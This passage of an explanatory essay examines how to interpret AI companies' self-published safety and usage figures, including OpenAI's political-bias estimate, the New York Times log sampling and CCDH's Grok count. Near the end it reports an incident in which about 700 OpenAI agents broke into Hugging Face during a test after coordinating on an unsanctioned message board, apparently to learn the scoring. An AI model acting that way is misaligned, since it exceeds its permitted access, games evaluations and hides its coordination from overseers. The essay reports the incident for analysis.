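Eighteen days before the mental-health figures came out, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The denominator includes recipes, spreadsheet formulas and holiday plans, where political bias would hardly ever arise. If 1 per cent of replies dealt with politics (an invented figure), the estimate would allow bias in up to 1 per cent of those, and if only one reply in 1,000 did, it would allow up to 10 per cent. OpenAI accepts that the rate is low partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions.

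The threshold is unclear as well. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored replies from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The standard was so strict that even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero. OpenAI must therefore have counted only scores above some threshold when it said that almost no real replies showed "any signs" of bias, but it doesn't give that threshold or the sample size. Even if the grader had found no biased replies, OpenAI would have needed to test about 30,000 replies to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.01 per cent.

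The same post contains a more informative test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 stayed close to neutral on mild questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal wording produced the most bias in the models. Bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than for earlier models.

Critics on the right weren't reassured. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, called the post a "startling admission" and cited studies done since GPT-5's launch, including its own research on left-wing bias, as evidence that the problem remained. The group campaigns against such bias, so it and OpenAI have opposing interests in the results of these studies.

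Figures from outside tests needn't conflict with OpenAI's estimate. An outside test might put 100 political questions to ChatGPT and judge 30 of the answers slanted. That result would be compatible with OpenAI's estimate if people asked questions like those in fewer than one message in 3,000. The 30 per cent would matter much more to someone who uses ChatGPT to follow politics.

The two sides may also mean different things by bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article on the post, argues that OpenAI is mainly measuring whether the model validates the user's opinions, which isn't the same as whether it tells the truth. OpenAI also left out answers that depend on web search, where a slant could come from the choice of sources. Outsiders can repeat the hard test with their own questions and add web search, but they can't check the 0.01 per cent figure.

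Anthropic's figure of 9 per cent for sycophancy in requests for personal guidance has a more helpful denominator, because it leaves out every other kind of conversation. If these requests made up 5 per cent of all Claude's conversations (again an invented figure), and nobody counted sycophancy in the rest, Anthropic could have reported the same result as 0.45 per cent. The higher figure is less flattering, but it helps people know when to be on their guard. It still depends on Anthropic's own classifier, so readers should also ask about the classifier's errors.

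### Teenagers and the 15-minute average

By October 2026 OpenAI was publishing figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of them used it for more than three hours without a break. The 15-minute average doesn't show how unevenly teenagers use it. Parents worry about the heaviest users, but if 2 per cent of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average.

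OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager paused or left within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The company took this as a sign that its measures work. But many conversations end within any given five minutes, with or without a reminder. To show that the reminder made a difference, OpenAI would need to withhold it from a random group of teenagers and see how many of them stopped anyway.

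On the same day, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" after testing more than 4,000 prompts. The nonprofit's testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent got an alert. (The refusal of explicit sexual roleplay did hold up.)

OpenAI replied that the alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever produced an alert. The strength of the evidence depends on how many accounts were linked for long enough. Twelve tests on such accounts without an alert would mean that alerts probably work less than 22 per cent of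 the time, while four would be compatible with a success rate as high as 53 per cent.

OpenAI's figures on time spent are not relevant to this dispute. The company could largely settle it by publishing what share of dangerous conversations on linked accounts led to an alert, and how long the alerts took.

Many company reports contain only totals, which are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter. Higher totals next year could mean more abuse, more users, a better classifier or a lower bar for reporting. OpenAI has promised a fuller report on violence prevention for early 2027.

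### What companies gain and risk

These figures are worth considering even though an interested party produced them. No outsider could have estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. The figure also wasn't obviously good for OpenAI, which was facing a lawsuit from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself. The company must have expected headlines putting the number at a million people.

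Inventing a figure would also be dangerous for a company, because employees would know and opponents in a lawsuit can demand the records behind it. A company has much more freedom to choose among true figures. The political-bias estimate came out less than three months after the Trump administration barred "woke" AI from federal contracts, so OpenAI had a good reason to prefer a denominator that produced a tiny number. The mental-health post led with the improvement of 65 to 80 per cent and reported how many people were in trouble only as a percentage.

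A reader can therefore usually trust that the company found what it says it found, under its own definitions. Those definitions deserve the most suspicion. It helps to recalculate the figure with another denominator, and to look for the denominator that the company must have had but didn't publish.

### When silence is evidence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. They argued that buyers should treat the seller's silence as bad news, and in the simplest case as the worst possible news. The same reasoning applies to a figure that a company doesn't publish.

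Suppose chatbots give bad replies to distressed users at rates spread evenly between 0 and 10 per cent, and each company knows its own rate. If a company says nothing, the public might assume the average, 5 per cent. Every company with a rate below 5 per cent then gains by publishing. Once those have published, the silent companies must have rates between 5 and 10 per cent, so the public assumes 7.5 per cent. Companies between 5 and 7.5 per cent then gain by publishing. This repeats until only a company at 10 per cent has nothing to gain, and the public assumes that any silent company has that rate.

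The argument needs several conditions, and each can fail:

- The company has to know its rate, and the public has to know that it knows. If half the companies had never measured theirs, silence would raise the public's estimate only from 5 to about 5.9 per cent.
- Publishing has to be free. If it did as much damage as an extra 3 percentage points on the rate, because of lawsuits or headlines for example, every company above 4 per cent would keep quiet, and silence would suggest about 7 per cent.
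- The public has to be able to trust what a company publishes. If companies can lie safely, a good figure proves little and a missing one proves less.
- People have to notice the silence and hold it against the company. In practice, a chatbot maker that publishes nothing about suicidal users gets no headline about a million of them.

OpenAI didn't meet the first condition in early 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so its silence about distressed users that spring was hardly evidence of how many there were. The company can be criticised for not looking, but that is a separate criticism.

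By October 2025 that excuse no longer applied to the rate of bad replies. OpenAI couldn't have calculated a 65 per cent fall in bad replies in real conversations without estimating the rate before and after, yet it published only the fall. That is some evidence that the rates would have looked bad, but not strong evidence, because estimates for such rare events are very uncertain and a plaintiff's lawyer could have used any number.

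The lack of new user shares in the May 2026 post is even weaker evidence. After the GPT-5.1 launch, OpenAI said it would keep measuring bad replies in real use, so it probably had something to report. But the May post was about a new safety feature, and the company had already warned that its methods would change. A reader might become slightly more inclined to think the numbers hadn't improved much, but should reverse that shift if OpenAI publishes them.

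## Finding out who can check the claim

OpenAI could estimate how ChatGPT's replies to distressed users had changed because it has the conversations, and nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation. This is an example of access asymmetry, the difference between what a company and outsiders can observe about the company's model. It is worth asking who could settle an argument about a chatbot before joining it, since people can trade screenshots for months when none of them can see the relevant records.

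### What each party can see

| Who | What they can see | Claims they can settle | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own chats and settings | Existence | Everyone else's chats |
| Researcher with the API | Answers to as many questions as they can afford | Existence; comparison on a fixed set of questions; some causes, such as a system prompt | The app, and what real users ask |
| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the agreement covers, which may include unreleased models and internal records | The same, plus more causes, and frequency if the agreement covers users' chats | Whatever the agreement leaves out |
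| Court | Records it orders someone to hand over | Existence, frequency and comparison in past use | Deleted records, and usually the current model |
| Company | Logs, training data and every version of the model | All except motive, if it looks | Deleted chats, and what users do afterwards |

Nobody listed in the table can settle a claim about motive through access alone. Reading a model's reasoning helps, and so does retraining the model to test rival explanations, as Anthropic did after the blackmail study, but people can still disagree about what the results mean.

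A company can also miss a fault that it is in the best position to find. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update, and some of Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Chat logs also don't record what users do afterwards, so OpenAI can see that ChatGPT praised someone for stopping their medication, but not whether that person really stopped.

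### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The longest public fight over access began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models. Exhibit J of its complaint showed ChatGPT reproducing Times articles. The next month OpenAI called such copying "a rare bug". In February 2024 it told the court that the Times had manipulated its prompts to force the copying. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that such prompting "is not how people use ChatGPT".

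Both positions could be true. The exhibit supported the claim that OpenAI's model can produce copied articles, while OpenAI claimed that ordinary users rarely receive them. Neither side had given a rate.

The Times also had records that OpenAI wanted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it. Without these, OpenAI couldn't tell how many attempts had failed for each one that worked.

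To find out how often ordinary users received copied text, somebody had to search their conversations. The Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI requested relevant logs in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it compresses old conversations, so it couldn't search for a phrase without decompressing billions of them. The two sides therefore negotiated over a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

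In August 2025 the publishers chose the conversations from a list OpenAI supplied, which gave details such as dates but not the text of the conversations. PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* describes the chosen conversations as a random sample of complete consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded conversations from business customers and the API.

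Sample size mattered because the behaviour was rare. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations would be relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. That is enough to estimate an overall rate, but split across the publishers' 19 news outlets it averages only about 10 to 60 conversations each. A sample of 120 million would have given each outlet six times as many.

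In October 2025, after the sample had been chosen, OpenAI proposed to hand over only the conversations that matched a search for the publishers' content and to describe the rest using classifiers, without revealing the text. The publishers asked the court for the whole sample. On 7 November Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute over evidence, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

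District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he found no rule requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method. He also agreed that chats unrelated to the publishers could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

### Why matches alone were not enough

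OpenAI's offer would still have let anyone calculate a rate by dividing the number of matches by the 20 million conversations in the random sample. But the number of matches would have depended on how OpenAI searched. A search for exact copies, for example, would miss an article in which the model had changed a word in every line. If the search found 24 conversations but caught only a quarter of the real cases, the true number would be 96, and someone who saw only the 24 could not find the other 72.

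With the entire sample, the publishers could run a looser search and compare the results. They could also study questions that no keyword search can answer, such as how often people use ChatGPT instead of reading a newspaper. In a letter opposing OpenAI's request for reconsideration, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) cited OpenAI's research suggesting that 14 to 24 per cent of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes.

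The letter also unfairly dismissed OpenAI's privacy argument as a pretext, even if it was right about the motive. Removing names and phone numbers from a chat still leaves whatever else the user wrote about an illness, a debt or an immigration case. OpenAI pointed out that after AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. The Times had also successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chatbot logs, partly to protect its journalism.

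The users in the sample had no chance to object. Willison (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI compared the order to letting people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". But the court had not made the chats public. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, given the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order that restricted how evidence could be used.

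The publishers needed to search all 20 million conversations but not to read them all. Their experts could have run any search they liked on a secure computer, opening only the matches and a small random sample of the rest. That would have protected most users' privacy without putting OpenAI in charge of the search. OpenAI says it provided access under tight controls designed to prevent irrelevant chats from being copied.

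### What the logs showed

The first results appeared in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. OpenAI's expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the sample of 20 million conversations. The memorandum also summarises several other studies, including the publishers' own:

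| What the experts examined | Whose experts | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million real conversations | OpenAI's | 24 cases of copying, or 0.00012% |
| Real conversations, in separate analyses | The publishers' | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| Over 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 random works | OpenAI's | No copying |
| Over 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 works | OpenAI's | 2.3% of the text, on average |
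| Over 250 million prompts, using non-public models and special API settings | Three publisher groups' | Parts of under 2.6% of works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those works |

The count of 24 is small, so allowing for chance alone, the true average could be anywhere from about 15 to 36 cases per 20 million conversations, or roughly one in 1.3 million to one in 550,000. "Rare" was a fair description across that range, but the total could still be large. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, and at the observed rate, every ten billion would contain about 12,000 cases.

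The range of rates from the publishers' experts mixes different measures. The lowest rate, 0.000002 per cent, would be less than half a conversation in a sample of 20 million, so the expert must have used another denominator, such as messages, or a different set of logs. The highest rate is easier to compare because it would mean 22 conversations, close to the 24 that OpenAI's expert found.

The longest copied passages reported from the conversations were 29 and 43 words long. Researchers who study memorised text usually require about 38 words, so some of these cases might not count as copying in their studies. The 24 cases don't include close paraphrases, which the Times's complaint also covered. For books, OpenAI reports a rate of at most 0.00007 per cent of conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

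### How far the sample can be trusted

In July 2026, before OpenAI published these results, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample. They alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting conversations after a court ordered it to preserve them, and had replaced about a tenth of the chosen sample because of deletions and a processing error. They also wrote that OpenAI's first version had 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made it "unusable". A better version arrived a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but it still hid some of the publishers' names and web addresses, which made it harder to search.

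The replacements alone can't have turned a common behaviour into a rare one. Suppose all 24 cases came from the 18 million original conversations, and the two million that OpenAI replaced would have contained more. To raise the total tenfold, those two million would have needed 216 cases, a rate about 80 times that of the other 18 million.

Chats that users had already deleted are a more serious problem, because they could never have been selected. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it was a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If users had deleted a third of all chats, and copying was ten times as common in those as in the rest (both figures are invented), the true rate would be four times the measured one, but still only about one conversation in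 200,000.

OpenAI also changed the product during the two years the sample covers. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block copied text. A low average over the two years could hide a higher rate before the filter. The publishers also say the sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web, which is a separate way it can reproduce them.

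The publishers' most damaging allegation is that OpenAI concealed what it could search. They write that OpenAI already had 78 million conversations with personal details removed while it was telling the court that it had no tool for searching large sets of conversations for the publishers' content. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

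The publishers' side has also had problems with disclosure. OpenAI says the plaintiffs withdrew a study in October 2026, after the court granted a motion in which OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study without disclosing the funding.

OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a filing on 23 October 2026. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that the court had not ruled on OpenAI's arguments. On 6 November, with the question of fair use still undecided, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

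The evidence so far supports both the Times's claim that ChatGPT could copy its articles and OpenAI's claim that ordinary users seldom received long copies. It took more than two and a half years to get a published rate, which describes products people used from 2022 to 2024. The legal question is separate, because a court could find training on the articles unlawful even if ChatGPT had never reproduced one.

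### When the outputs are public

Outsiders can count much faster when a chatbot posts its replies in public, as Grok does on X. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that people had posted there. The following month the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It had drawn a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that time, and judged 65 per cent of them to be sexualised:

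0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

With a sample that large, chance adds an error of less than one percentage point. CCDH's other estimate, of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is less precise because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. Chance gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

CCDH's larger figure depends more on its definition of a sexualised image than on chance, because it counted people in swimwear and underwear as well as more explicit images. The New York Times estimated from its own count over nine days that at least 41 per cent of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The two counts differ partly because CCDH also included men and children. Neither team needed permission from X's owner to find the total number of images Grok had posted.

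CCDH did not analyse the prompts, so its total can't show how many images were photographs of real people altered without their consent. The total also excludes images made privately in Grok's own app. By the time CCDH published, X had responded to the behaviour by limiting image generation on the site to paying users, and then by announcing a block on editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Those measures didn't provide a competing estimate of how widespread the behaviour was.

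### What gets in the way of outside tests

Researchers who test a private chatbot have to create their own sample, and the company's rules can limit how they do it. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden users from extracting output automatically or bypassing safeguards. A researcher who sends thousands of questions through the app, or tests whether a safeguard can be defeated, may lose their account.

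Companies also hide much of the text that models write before answering. They have reason to, since a rival could train its own model on that text, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about why a model acted as it did. When Claude Code's thinking was hidden in March 2026, Vanik could only estimate how much there was.

Safeguards can make it unclear which model a researcher has tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes this problem in independent evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers intercepted questions that appeared to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered these questions instead. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so a tester who read just the answers would have credited them to Fable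 5. The API returned a refusal unless the tester had chosen to send the question on to Opus 4.8.

The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures, which lowered its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 40 per cent of the correct answers in the higher score.

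Both scores are useful if readers know what they measure. The higher score shows how well the product works with the fallback switched on. The lower one shows how much a user gets from Fable 5 alone, but it doesn't measure the model's knowledge of biology, because the classifier blocked questions before they reached the model. The difference was small in subjects that rarely triggered the classifiers, and the score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent.

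Another tester, the ARC Prize Foundation, could not publish a verified score for Fable 5. The foundation keeps some of its reasoning problems secret so that companies can't train on them. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, so the foundation declined to run those tests. Anthropic may have needed the records to detect misuse, but the rule meant that an outside tester could check the model only by giving Anthropic its questions.

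### Giving outsiders more access

One remedy is for a company to let evaluators work inside it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

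OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's August 2026 investigation of a security incident shows what internal records can add. Outsiders already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test the month before. METR established that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also found evidence about motive that the break-in alone could not have provided. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

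An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. If it can publish only with the company's approval, its reports are selected evidence, because readers may never see the bad results. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports removes most of that problem. Some of it returns if a company can redact a rate or a denominator, so evaluators should say how much the company removed and whether the missing parts would change their conclusions. A delay in publication matters more if it lasts until after a model's launch, when customers have already made their choice.

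The agreements also depend on the company's continued cooperation, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid conflict with it. Most of these organisations concentrate on serious risks from advanced AI. They could investigate why Claude Code began reading fewer files in February 2026, but they weren't set up to answer that kind of question.

Researchers without an agreement need a different kind of protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Companies might worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so the promise would need conditions, such as requiring researchers to report dangerous faults to the company before making them public. The promise would make audits safer to run,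 but researchers still wouldn't know how often a fault occurs in other people's chats.

Groups that investigate a company risk being sued. X sued CCDH in 2023 over how it had collected data for earlier reports about the site. A US judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but a smaller group might not have been able to afford the defence.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some researchers a right to data. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to public health. The researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The law also gives researchers a right to data that is already public on those services. In December 2025 the European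 Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

These rules cover a standalone chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. Google's search engine already has that status, so an approved researcher studying medical misinformation could request a random sample of the AI Overviews that Europeans see, which Oumi's test lacked.
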